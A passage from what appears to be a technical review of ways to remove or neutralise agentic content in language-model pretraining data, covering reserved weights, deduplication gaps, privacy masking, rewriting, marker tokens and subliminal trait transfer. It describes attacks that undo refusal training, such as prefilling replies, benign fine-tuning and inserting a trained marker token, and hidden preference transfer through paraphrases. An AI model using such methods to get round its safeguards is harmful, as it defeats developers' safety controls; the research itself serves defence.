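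In their experiment with Spanish and English children's stories, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total Spanish text, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. For their largest model, with 64 million parameters, the leak stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Once the labelled Spanish had trained the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too.

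Spanish is easy to detect because nearly every word is recognizably Spanish. Biology in Wikipedia is harder because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain it. For the biology experiment, the table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need, compared with the full run, to match each method's loss. A negative figure means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one, because it had trained on more of the kind of text being tested.

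| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Dropping biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Dropping related articles too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The reserved weights removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter, but they were the only method that slowed the learning of general knowledge.

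Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead added removable modules to each layer, in models of up to five billion parameters. With complete labels, their method closely matched filtering. They then labelled only half the training data for an 800-million-parameter model. On the subjects they wanted to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The modular model, with its modules removed, did as well as one that had completed 60%. Some of that 60% reflects general language skill that any model would have. Confinement clearly reduces the effect of missing labels but doesn't eliminate it.

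*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) is closer to the agentic case, because it targets behaviours and uses monitors that systematically miss some of them. But it adds the removable parts to a finished model, so it doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining.

For pretraining, a developer could label the known collections of agent transcripts and hope that unlabelled repair stories would train the same reserved weights. Nobody has tested whether they would. Roland and colleagues warn that if an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. This could apply to planning, which is useful for nearly everything.

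### Where the steps break on a repair story

The phrase "then I restarted it" is agentic only because of the steps before it, whereas "catheter" is medical almost wherever it occurs. Ordinary autoencoder features are poorly suited to labels that depend on context in this way. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note that many features respond to particular words or grammatical patterns, while some traits of a reply are spread over many tokens. In one of their examples, a chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary features responded to digits and number puzzles, but only features trained on the average of the whole reply detected the error.

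In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features could find backtracking (giving up one line of reasoning for another), which is closer to agency. Words like "wait" are unreliable signs of it. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without that word, which also appears in ordinary requests like "Please wait by the entrance". After the experimenters removed such cue words, ordinary features found less than 5% of the backtracking, while features trained on averages over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens found 66%. Such a feature could suggest that a stretch contains backtracking, but not which token the backtracking starts with.

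Nobody has published an attempt to apply Rathi and Radford's steps to agentic text, so the following discussion of the rowing club's post is analysis, not a reported result.

The first problem is choosing the features. Their descriptions would likely be "server administration", "troubleshooting advice" or "first-person past tense". A strict judge would reject all three as not agentic, while a lenient one would accept the first two, even though they describe a subject, and perhaps the third, even though it covers most diaries.

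The strict test then favours rare features. Suppose a feature has the same strength on a share q of tokens and is silent on the rest. Where it is active, it stands

√((1 − q)/q)

standard deviations above its mean, counting the silent tokens. That reaches four only if q is at most 1/17, or about 6%. A feature for one rare drug passes easily, but a feature for "someone is working through a problem" could never pass in a sample where a tenth of the tokens belonged to such accounts. In the post, "server" and "log files" would probably get the label, and "then I restarted it" probably would not.

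Spreading the label to neighboring tokens makes the edges of the labeled passage less accurate. The spread stops at the first token on which no chosen feature is active, so it might leave out a plain phrase in the middle of the repair. After the repair, "the disk is still small" is about servers again, so the label could continue into the volunteer's harmless question. The small classifier can read the whole post at once, but its models were trained on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it could miss distant context in longer documents. For example, a forged letter in chapter nine of a book may be agentic only because of a grudge in chapter two.

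Even careful human readers would disagree about where the repair begins and ends. "The site had stopped responding" describes a fault, not an action, but it supplies the goal. Finding the disk full is an observation, and "It has run fine since" reports the outcome. Suppose one reader marks all 200 tokens of the repair and another marks only the 120 that describe actions. F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two lengths, so their agreement is (2 × 120) / (200 + 120) = 0.75, and a classifier that copied the second reader perfectly would get the same score against the first.

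Sentence labels from a strong language model look like a better starting point than autoencoder features. The model can read the whole post, follow a written definition and mark the sentences where the volunteer diagnoses and fixes the fault. Rathi and Radford's coarse-label result suggests that a small classifier could learn from such labels. In their case, however, distinctive medical words made up for the imprecision. A developer could check whether an agentic classifier had learned more than vocabulary by testing it on repair stories without the usual technical words, and on technical questions in which nobody repairs anything.

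## Cutting duplicated and private passages: what gaps do to the remaining text

Cutting the repair that a classifier marked in the rowing club's post leaves a gap in the text. Nobody has measured the effect of such gaps in a corpus stripped of agentic content. But developers routinely cut passages that appear elsewhere or contain private details, and some have tested how well models learn from the remaining text.

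### Duplicated passages

The same legal notice may appear on thousands of web pages that otherwise differ. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, compared several ways of handling such repeats while building a web corpus of five trillion tokens. They searched for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere, and tested cutting each stretch, excluding it from the training loss, or dropping the whole document. They tried dropping every document with a repeat, and dropping only those in which repeats exceeded a set share of the text.

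For each version, the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens and averaged its scores on three language tests. For the second column of scores, the team first removed near-identical documents from the data.

| Treatment of repeated passages | Passage treatment alone | Near-identical documents removed first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 46.6 |
| Loss masking | 45.8 | 46.3 |
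| Cutting | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Dropping documents with any repeat | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Dropping documents with many repeats | 48.0 | 47.3 |

According to the paper's appendix, masking did consistently worse than the other treatments, and dropping probably did slightly better than cutting. According to the main text, the choice made no significant difference. The team reports no repeated runs, so dropping's small lead over cutting could be chance. They chose cutting because dropping would have left too little text for the corpus size they wanted.

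Masking, which leaves every document intact, scored about a point lower than cutting. If gaps did serious harm, masking should have scored higher. It may have scored lower because the masked tokens used up part of the 30 billion training tokens without teaching the model to predict anything.

Removing duplicates is a mild test of the harm from gaps, however, because most duplicates are menus, notices and advertisements that the rest of the page seldom refers to. The end of the rowing post, by contrast, depends on the repair. Removing duplicates is also useful in itself, and that benefit can hide the harm from gaps.

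The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Its developers grouped identical paragraphs and deleted between 10% and 50% of the copies in each group. They expected more deletion to make the corpus more varied but its documents less coherent. After fine-tuning, the average score rose from 47.9 with no deletion to 53.0 at 30%, then fell to 52.3 at 50%. The developers conclude that variety matters more than coherence. But variety, coherence and the amount of text all changed together, so the drop at 50% could have come from broken documents, lost text or chance.

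Results from other corpora are mixed. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports several attempts to cut repeated lines after removing near-identical documents, all of which made the model worse. These attempts removed between 78% and 85% of the tokens. Gaps probably weren't the main cause, because dropping whole pages that shared a web address, which leaves no gaps, also made the model worse.

The newest comparison, in Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), favours cutting repeated passages. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Tencent model on about 295 billion tokens from differently cleaned versions of FineWeb-Edu. The average score over eight tests was 51.9 with no further cleaning, 51.5 after removing near-identical documents, and 52.9 after also cutting repeated passages. Their method keeps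 more copies of a passage if it is short or uncommon, and it cut about 10% of the text that remained after the document step. A stricter version that kept only one copy of each passage cut 21% and scored 52.1. The researchers attribute the lower score to the loss of useful repeats, but they did not measure the effect of gaps separately.

Some pipelines remove only whole documents, while others also cut passages. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing whole documents and accepting some wrongful removals for the sake of speed. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing near-duplicate documents, then cutting repeated passages from the rest while keeping at least one copy of each. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents a Thai corpus, describes abandoning paragraph cuts because line breaks in Thai web text don't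 reliably show where a paragraph ends. Agentic passages pose the same problem in any language, since a story about a repair needn't begin or end at a line break.

Deduplication also leaves one copy of each passage in the data, where the model can still learn from it. A filter for agentic content has to remove every copy, so the model can't recover the missing context from another page.

### Private details and a mixed rule

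Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, used fixed text patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in a three-trillion-token English corpus. If a document had five or fewer such details, they replaced each with a marker naming its type. If it had more, they dropped the document. Replacement affected 0.02% of documents, and dropping affected 0.001%.

The number of personal details in a document is a rough guide to what kind of document it is. Removing the one contact address from a news article leaves the rest of the article intact. A page with two hundred phone numbers is probably a directory, and replacing them all would leave a list of markers with little else to learn from. Dropping the whole page loses little and avoids the risk of keeping numbers that the search patterns missed.

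The paper describes this as a rule about density, but the rule counts details without regard to length, so it would remove a book with six email addresses and keep a two-line message with five. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed lines containing menus, counters and similar clutter, but dropped the whole document if those lines held more than 5% of its words. To keep test questions out of the training data, the Beam team breaks each test item into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and drops any document, whatever its length, that contains at least 30% of an item's runs.

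These rules would treat agentic content differently. The rowing post has one agentic passage, the repair, which makes up 20% of the text. A count rule would cut only that passage, while a 5% rule would drop the whole post. Either rule would drop an agent transcript with forty turns, and nobody would need to recognise it as a transcript. But the count rule would also drop a long novel with six schemes in it, even if the schemes took up only a few pages.

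Soldaini and colleagues found that replacing private details or removing them made no difference to model performance. They expected this because the rule affected only 0.02% of documents. If that share applies to the 3.7 billion web pages in the final corpus, the rule affected about 750,000 pages, too few to show up in general tests of a model.

They also varied the rule by type of text. They removed whole Reddit posts that contained private details, because most posts are short, and whole code files that contained passwords or similar secrets. From web pages, they cut individual sentences that classifiers scored as hateful or sexually explicit. This filter is a better test of what gaps do, since it removed far more text. A lenient threshold removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, and a strict one removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Models with 1.2 billion parameters generally scored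 better with the strict threshold. Cutting sentences that made up as much as a third of the text therefore did no visible net harm, but the tests consisted mostly of short questions and would hardly show whether a model had become worse at following a long account.

In another of their experiments, training on each Reddit post and comment as a separate document gave better scores than joining a whole thread into one. They suspect that the joined threads scored worse because of their artificial layout. Splitting a support thread this way would separate the fault, the suggested remedy and the report that it worked, without any classifier. It is unknown whether this would also weaken what a model learns about solving problems.

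### Masking what another model finds surprising

Fixed patterns work for phone numbers because phone numbers look alike. Tyagi and colleagues wanted a method for secrets with no standard form, and used a second, publicly available model as a reference. For each run of four tokens, Surprise Masking computes

surprise = −¼ Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁),

where the sum covers the four tokens and p is the reference model's probability. Four tokens of ordinary code that the model gives a probability of one half each have a surprise of 0.69. Four tokens of a random account number, at one in a thousand each, have a surprise of 6.9.

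In the experiment on private values, the method masked a token only if all four runs containing it were above a threshold. It then masked exact copies of the masked string elsewhere in that invented person's code. This form of the method uses loss masking, so it leaves no gaps in the text.

Masking sharply reduced the fine-tuned model's recall of private values, as described in the medical comparison above. The team found a similar effect when pretraining a 124-million-parameter model. Without masking, a similar attack approximately recovered 97% of the values. An intermediate threshold cut this to 18% and the strictest to 2%, while masking the same number of random tokens left it above 90%. At the strictest fine-tuning setting, the attacker still recovered 9.3% of account numbers but no usernames, folder paths or recovery passwords.

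The method also masked harmless text. At the most lenient pretraining setting, it masked 86,067 tokens, which included about 60% of the private ones. Even if all the masked tokens were private, the data held at most about 144,000 private tokens. The strictest setting masked 181,066 tokens, so at least 37,000 of them, about a fifth, were harmless. The same calculation for fine-tuning gives a harmless share of at least 8%.

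In fine-tuning, these mistakes did not noticeably hurt the model's code. The model solved 60.6% of tasks without masking and somewhat more with the strictest masking, though the difference may be noise. The experiment on programmers' quirks shows more clearly how wrongful masking can do harm in pretraining. This table gives the loss on correct solutions to coding tasks, where lower is better.

| Masking during pretraining | Tasks where a quirk appeared | Loss on correct code |
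|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 1.205 |
| Exactly the quirks | 2.2% | 1.196 |
| Surprising tokens, lenient | 7.9% | 1.329 |
| Surprising tokens, intermediate | 4.4% | 1.340 |
| Surprising tokens, strict | 2.4% | 2.902 |

Masking harmed the model only when it covered the wrong tokens. At the strict setting, these mistakes cut the probability of a typical correct token to less than a fifth of what it had been. A developer with an imprecise classifier for agentic content could see a similar pattern.

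When developers delete flagged text instead of masking it, each wrongly flagged passage leaves a gap in the remaining text. Tyagi and colleagues also tested deletion, by planting useless lines in short programs. In three of four versions of the test, the method found every planted line, but 43% of the lines it flagged belonged to the original program. Deleting those original lines could easily break the program.

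### Broken joins, learned markers and revealing gaps

A cut can damage the remaining text in at least three ways. The most obvious is a broken join, as when "It has run fine since" in the rowing post directly follows a sentence about the hosting bill. The evidence on broken joins is indirect, because the experiments above measured only the total effect of removing text. A direct test would cut random harmless passages of the same length from the same kinds of documents, train a model on the result, and compare its loss on intact documents with that of a model trained without cuts. None of these teams reports such a test. The "hidden" placeholders in the medical experiment did no clear harm to performance on other subjects, but removing medical terms may do less damage than removing other kinds of text.

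Some teams take precautions anyway. Tencent's method deletes repeated text only if it runs to at least 100 characters, and never cuts inside a recognised block of code. The Olmo 3 developers also remove short scraps of text stranded between two repeated passages. Both precautions make the remaining text tidier but the removal less accurate. A 100-character minimum would leave an isolated "then I restarted it" in the corpus, while removing stranded scraps would take out a harmless remark in the middle of a repair. The Tencent team did not test its rule separately, so nobody knows how much it improves coherence.

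Placeholders can cause a second kind of damage, because a model may learn to expect them or write them itself. Even if the developer turns off the loss on a placeholder, it remains in the model's context, and the model can learn what tends to follow it. If one placeholder always stands for agentic content, the text after it will often report how an action turned out, so the placeholder becomes a label for the content the developer wanted to hide.

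So far, this risk rests mostly on argument. Dolma's tests covered general performance, and its markers were rare. Roughly 14% of web segments in Xu and colleagues' sample contained a workflow, about 700 times the share of Dolma documents that received a marker. Segments and documents are different units, but markers for agentic content would clearly be much more common. Another option is to fill the gap with something plausible, such as an invented name. *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on text refilled this way were about as accurate as models trained on the original text.

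Third, the position of a gap and the text around it can reveal what was there. In a related privacy study, Tyagi and colleagues ran a privacy filter over 200 biographical transcripts, and another model could still identify the person in 52% of them. Several ordinary facts together can point to one individual. Similarly, the set of agent transcripts that survive a filter can reveal a removed behaviour.

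Partial removal may even strengthen what a model learns. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that ended with a secret four-digit code. The model always trained on predicting the code in the rewritten email. When the original email also showed the code, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions. When the experimenters removed the code from the original, the model had to produce it from memory, and could memorise it after very few repetitions.

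A filter that cuts the first mention of something and misses the second creates the same situation. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, and Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their claims to that stage, but the mechanism doesn't obviously depend on fine-tuning. The mechanism also suggests an advantage to leaving text visible and masking its loss. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) does this with a model that fills in blanks, which can read identifying words as context but never has to predict them. Keeping those words visible improved the model's other predictions, with little added risk that it would repeat them.

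### A missing phone number and a missing decision

How much a gap gives away depends on how well the remaining text predicts what was removed. In bits, the information still missing is

−log₂ p(removed content | remaining text).

Suppose a notice reads "To book a boat, call ____ before noon". Readers can tell that a phone number is missing, but not which one. If the area code is obvious and seven digits remain, there are ten million possibilities, so the gap hides about 23 bits of information. The sentence is still easy to understand, and a model trained on it learns that people book boats by phone, which is harmless.

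Now suppose the rowing post loses only the volunteer's decision. The volunteer finds the disk full of old log files, and after the gap the site works again. The volunteer could have deleted the files, moved them elsewhere or bought a bigger disk. If these are equally likely, only 1.6 bits are missing. The later remark that "the disk is still small" rules out a bigger disk, which leaves one bit missing. Someone learning to repair a server needs to know which option the volunteer chose, but not the exact wording of the missing sentence, which is much harder to guess.

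Surprise Masking would probably not mask that decision, since a good reference model would predict it. In a separate test, surprise was a weak guide to unwanted content of this kind. It ranked an insecure piece of code above a secure one only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For tokens in private values, the figure was 88%.

Cutting the decision could also turn the post into an exercise. If a later sentence mentions "clearing out the logs", the model has to predict those words from the fault alone. The email model also had to produce a code it couldn't see, but here the model can work out the answer, so training would reward it for diagnosing the fault. No experiment has tested whether this teaches the model more than leaving the repair in place.

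Wider cuts reduce the problem. Removing all 200 tokens of the repair hides both the fault and the decision, though a reader could still infer a disk problem from the next sentence. Removing that sentence too leaves a description of a rowing club and a question about renting a bigger machine. If later paragraphs of a post keep returning to the repair, cutting every mention could leave so little that dropping the whole document would be simpler.

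## Rewriting or relabelling a passage instead of cutting it

A developer can avoid leaving a gap by rewriting the passage, marking it or recasting it. Marking keeps the original words and puts a special token before them. Recasting turns the passage into a report that somebody wrote it. Suppose the volunteer's central sentence in the rowing post is "The disk was full of old log files, so I deleted them and restarted the server." The table shows what each method would put in the training data.

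| Method | What replaces the sentence |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | "Old log files had filled the disk, which took the site down for an evening." |
| Marking | a special token, followed by the original sentence |
| Recasting | "On 3 May, a member of the forum wrote: 'The disk was full of old log files, so I deleted them and restarted the server.'" |

Only the rewritten version hides what the volunteer did. The marked and recast versions still include every action, and the developer relies on training to change how the model uses that information.

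### Rewriting harmful web text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a four-step process to produce more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text. They wanted to keep the information in harmful pages but change how it was presented.

1. **Scoring.** GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the whole corpus, and each page got the higher of their two scores, so that little harmful text would slip through.
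2. **Rewriting.** For pages that scored 1 to 3, the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 wrote new versions that explained the risks. It used twelve prompts, which asked for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Every sentence had to be safe even out of context.
3. **Refusals.** Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why.
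4. **Moral education.** Llama turned those dialogues into articles about why the requests were wrong.

The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixes of this data and then gave them ordinary safety training, after which nearly all the models refused harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken safety training, and tested them again. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning, and its average score on general tests.

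| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral education added as well | 23.0% | 42.9% |

(The paper's main text gives 20.0% for the last compliance rate, while its chart gives 23.0%.)

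Filtering alone made the models 5 points worse, and adding the rewritten pages made them 10 points better than filtering did. Adding refusals brought another 8.5 points. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its own figures show only 2 to 5 points from that step. Refusals and moral education together account for about half of the total improvement over filtering, and both teach good behaviour, which goes beyond keeping a page's substance.

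The rewritten pages also contained such lessons, since they explained why the original material was harmful. No model in the comparison was trained on neutral rewrites, or on the same amount of unrelated synthetic text, so the benefit could come from the commentary rather than the surviving information. A 40-token summary of the volunteer's repair would contain no commentary, so it might improve a model's behaviour no more than cutting the repair would.

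In a later paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, and with ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe pages was the most willing to continue harmful prompts, and the models that started at 20% or 60% were the least willing. Filtering also came last in the earlier study, but the two studies share their data and several researchers, so the second is not an independent check.

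It is less clear whether rewriting preserves facts. In the first study, adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered the score on a trivia test from 34.6% to 33.0%. In the second, the model trained on rewrites and refusals from the start scored 12.7% on trivia, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. In one printed example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The printed part omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and says that the victims hung from trees, which the original page doesn't. A rewriter could also leave the log files out of the rowing post or invent a cause for the fault.

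### Facts that a rewrite leaves in place

Rewriting did worse than filtering in a more tightly controlled experiment. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes, so they knew exactly what a model had read. Some statements went from a drug to its outcome, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Others went from an outcome to a drug that causes it. The team counted only statements from a dangerous outcome to a drug as harmful, because those tell a reader how to hurt someone.

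The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models in two ways, by writing the first word of the model's reply and by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer.

| Pretraining data | First word supplied | Harmless fine-tuning |
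|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about dangerous outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |

The model in the first row was never trained on a harmful statement. But it was trained on the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, and it had learned from harmless examples to infer a drug from an outcome, so it could combine the two. The rewrites described the outcome as dangerous but probably still linked it to the drug, which would explain why rewriting protected the model less than removal did. Li and colleagues used a fixed template for the rewrites, so more careful rewriting might work better. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome stopped both attacks, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

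The two sets of results are consistent if rewriting mainly affects a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, which is what Maini and colleagues measured. In the artificial world, the harm came from a fact, so a rewrite that kept the fact would not remove the harm.

This matters for agentic content because a plan runs in the same direction as the harmful statements, from a wanted outcome to an action that brings it about. The rewritten sentence in the rowing post still says that old log files filled the disk and took the site down. A model that has learned from manuals and recipes to work back from a problem to a remedy can infer that deleting the files would help. Rewriting repair stories as plain cause and effect may change how a model tends to behave, but it would probably do little to limit what the model can do. To limit what it can do, a developer would also have to remove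 the facts about disks and log files.

### Preferences that pass through faithful paraphrases

The main objection to rewriting is that a language model does it, and the new text may carry traits of that model that no reader can see. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested this with paraphrases that kept the original meaning.

They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and think about it all the time. They then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated things, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words connected to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases for ten passes, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.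 They also trained a control copy on paraphrases that the same model had written without the instruction.

The copy whose teacher loved dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves. The team found no clear effect for owls.

The team then gave the dolphin-loving and eagle-loving models insults about their favourite animal to paraphrase, such as sentences calling dolphins bullies. The preference still passed to the new copies, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. In the control copies, which trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults, the preference stayed about the same as before. A different judge model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. A manual check of the rejected paraphrases of insults found nine that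 softened or reversed the meaning.

If goal-directed habits can pass between models the same way, a developer could check that every rewritten passage is free of actors, goals and actions and still pass on some of the rewriter's traits. This is a reasonable worry because most of today's capable rewriting models were trained as agents. It also applies to agent transcripts with the bad actions filtered out.

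However, several features of the experiment made transfer easy. Most importantly, the paraphraser and the trained model were copies of the same model. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, Llama wrote the new text and the team trained a model of a different design from scratch. Gisler and colleagues also told the paraphraser to "imbue" its answers with love for the animal. Their fine-tuning data contained only paraphrases, whereas pretraining would mix rewrites with text from millions of people, and they tested only preferences for animals.

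More recent work shows that transfer between different models is possible but much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on lists of numbers, instead of paraphrases, from a teacher model that favoured one animal. They counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any control model. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of the animal's name among those models, in percentage points.

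| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These rows come from Pythia, a family of small open models, and the last also involves OLMo, another open family. In some Pythia models, numbers drawn at random with the teacher's frequencies kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. If the same holds for prose, a rewriter's word choices might be enough to pass on a preference, regardless of the sentences' meaning.

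*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why transfer weakens between different models. A preference shifts the teacher's internal state in a certain direction, and the same shift helps a student predict the teacher's text. Part of that direction is specific to the teacher's model, so the shift helps a different kind of student less. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a rewriter from an unrelated model family. As Gisler and colleagues suggest, they can also record which model wrote each passage and test that model for the unwanted trait before using it.

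### Marking hazardous sentences

Marking avoids these problems because no model writes new text. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call their version Token Inoculation. It starts with a score for each sentence,

score(s) = cos(e(s), m − c).

In this formula, e(s) is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of sentence s. The average of e(s) over sentences with words from a list about manipulation is m, and the average over sentences with words from a clinical list is c. The cosine is near 1 if the sentence lies in the direction of manipulation and near −1 if it lies in the clinical direction. A sentence that scores above 0.15 gets a special token in front of it. This rule marked 40.5% of sentences in a collection of biology papers with possible uses in weapons.

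Training has two stages. In the first, a finished model trains further on 5,000 of the marked papers and 10,000 encyclopedia texts, with no training signal on the marker itself. In the second, the model learns to give hazardous answers to 2,000 questions when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions without the marker. This stage also includes about 7,000 ordinary examples. The marker never appears in deployment, so the model should refuse hazardous questions there.

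The table gives results for a model with 14 billion parameters. The hazardous questions are the ones about biological weapons that *Deep Ignorance* also used. The general score averages scores in biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Treatment | Hazardous questions | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| The same training without the marked answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
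| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

A score of 17.9% is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The knowledge is still in the model. Ordinary refusal training blocked more hazardous answers but also made the model refuse a great many harmless questions. The method lowered the general score more on other models. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model's general score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, and the model still answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly.

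Most of the effect comes from the second stage. Lee and colleagues score the result with the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. This score was 0.83 with marked papers and 0.70 when the first stage marked nothing. Marking far more or far fewer sentences also lowered it.

The method works only if users never have the weights. Typing the marker into a question doesn't help a user get hazardous answers, and refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly with it, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But training has taught the model to produce hazardous answers after the marker, so anyone with the weights could put the marker where it appeared in training. Lee and colleagues explicitly don't consider such attackers. Filtering is most useful for models that anyone can download, and marking doesn't protect those.

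Other teams train the model to predict a marker instead of reading it. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at 5% of positions in harmful text and trained the model to predict it there. As the model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the token. This cut compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning from 23.0% to 8.3%. When the team introduced the token only after pretraining, the figure was about 30%. Li and colleagues instead inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every stretch of up to about 100 words, so that the model learns to judge its own output as it writes. In their artificial world, adding verdicts to the filtered data cut the success rates of the two attacks to 7.6% and 2.2%, with no loss on safe questions. Both methods work only if the developer controls how the model generates text, or at least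 if the model continues to check its own output.

To use Token Inoculation on the rowing post, a developer would need to measure a different direction, perhaps from sentences that describe things to sentences in which someone acts toward a goal. "I deleted them and restarted the server" should then get a marker, and the description of the photo archive should not. Mistakes would do less damage than with cutting, because a wrongly marked sentence stays in the corpus. They would still matter, since marking too broadly in the biology experiment made the model refuse harmless questions too. Scoring sentences one at a time would also miss actions that are agentic only in context.

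The second stage would train the model to produce a plan after the marker and decline without it. The developer could then supply the marker only in products that are meant to take actions. That would be a form of access control, but the model would still have learned as much about pursuing goals as one trained on unfiltered data.

### Whether a model must know what it refuses

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more selectively if it retains more knowledge of the material it should refuse. Their 14-billion-parameter model refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions with ordinary refusal training, and 33 with Token Inoculation. To test whether knowledge was the cause, they trained models on hazardous answers and varied the share that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge distinguished better between hazardous and harmless questions, with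 a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. Training on wrong answers may also disrupt a model in other ways, so knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

In the medical filtering experiment, the model that had hardly seen medical terms refused health questions more readily than the unfiltered one. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because the models had to make different distinctions. The medical model only had to tell medicine from everything else, while theirs had to tell dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones that use the same words. Rathi and Radford, whose filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several unwanted subjects at once.

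Agentic content is closer to the biology case. A developer will usually want a model to help plan a server repair but refuse to plan a break-in, and the two plans share most of their vocabulary and many of their steps. Learning to distinguish them might be hard for a model that had seen few plans of any kind. A developer who intends to rely on refusals therefore has a reason to keep agentic text in some form, though nobody has tested this with agentic text.

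### Recasting text as evidence about its author

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design goes further than marking, because it changes what the model learns to predict. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text, so it learns to write as the volunteer would. The Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate whether statements are true.

Its training data would consist of two kinds of records. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven result. A communication record states that a named source wrote or said something at a certain time and place. Nearly all ordinary text would become communication records. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society would become a true record that the society made the claim, without implying that the claim is right. The paper calls this step contextualisation.

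Whenever a source claims something, the design adds a hidden variable for whether the claim is true. The model has to give that variable a probability in light of all the other records. A second component proposes further hidden explanations, such as the author's motives. The training target is

P(statement | all the records),

the probability that an ideal reasoner would give the statement after seeing the data. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts as explanations, because a single fact can account for what many different sources say.

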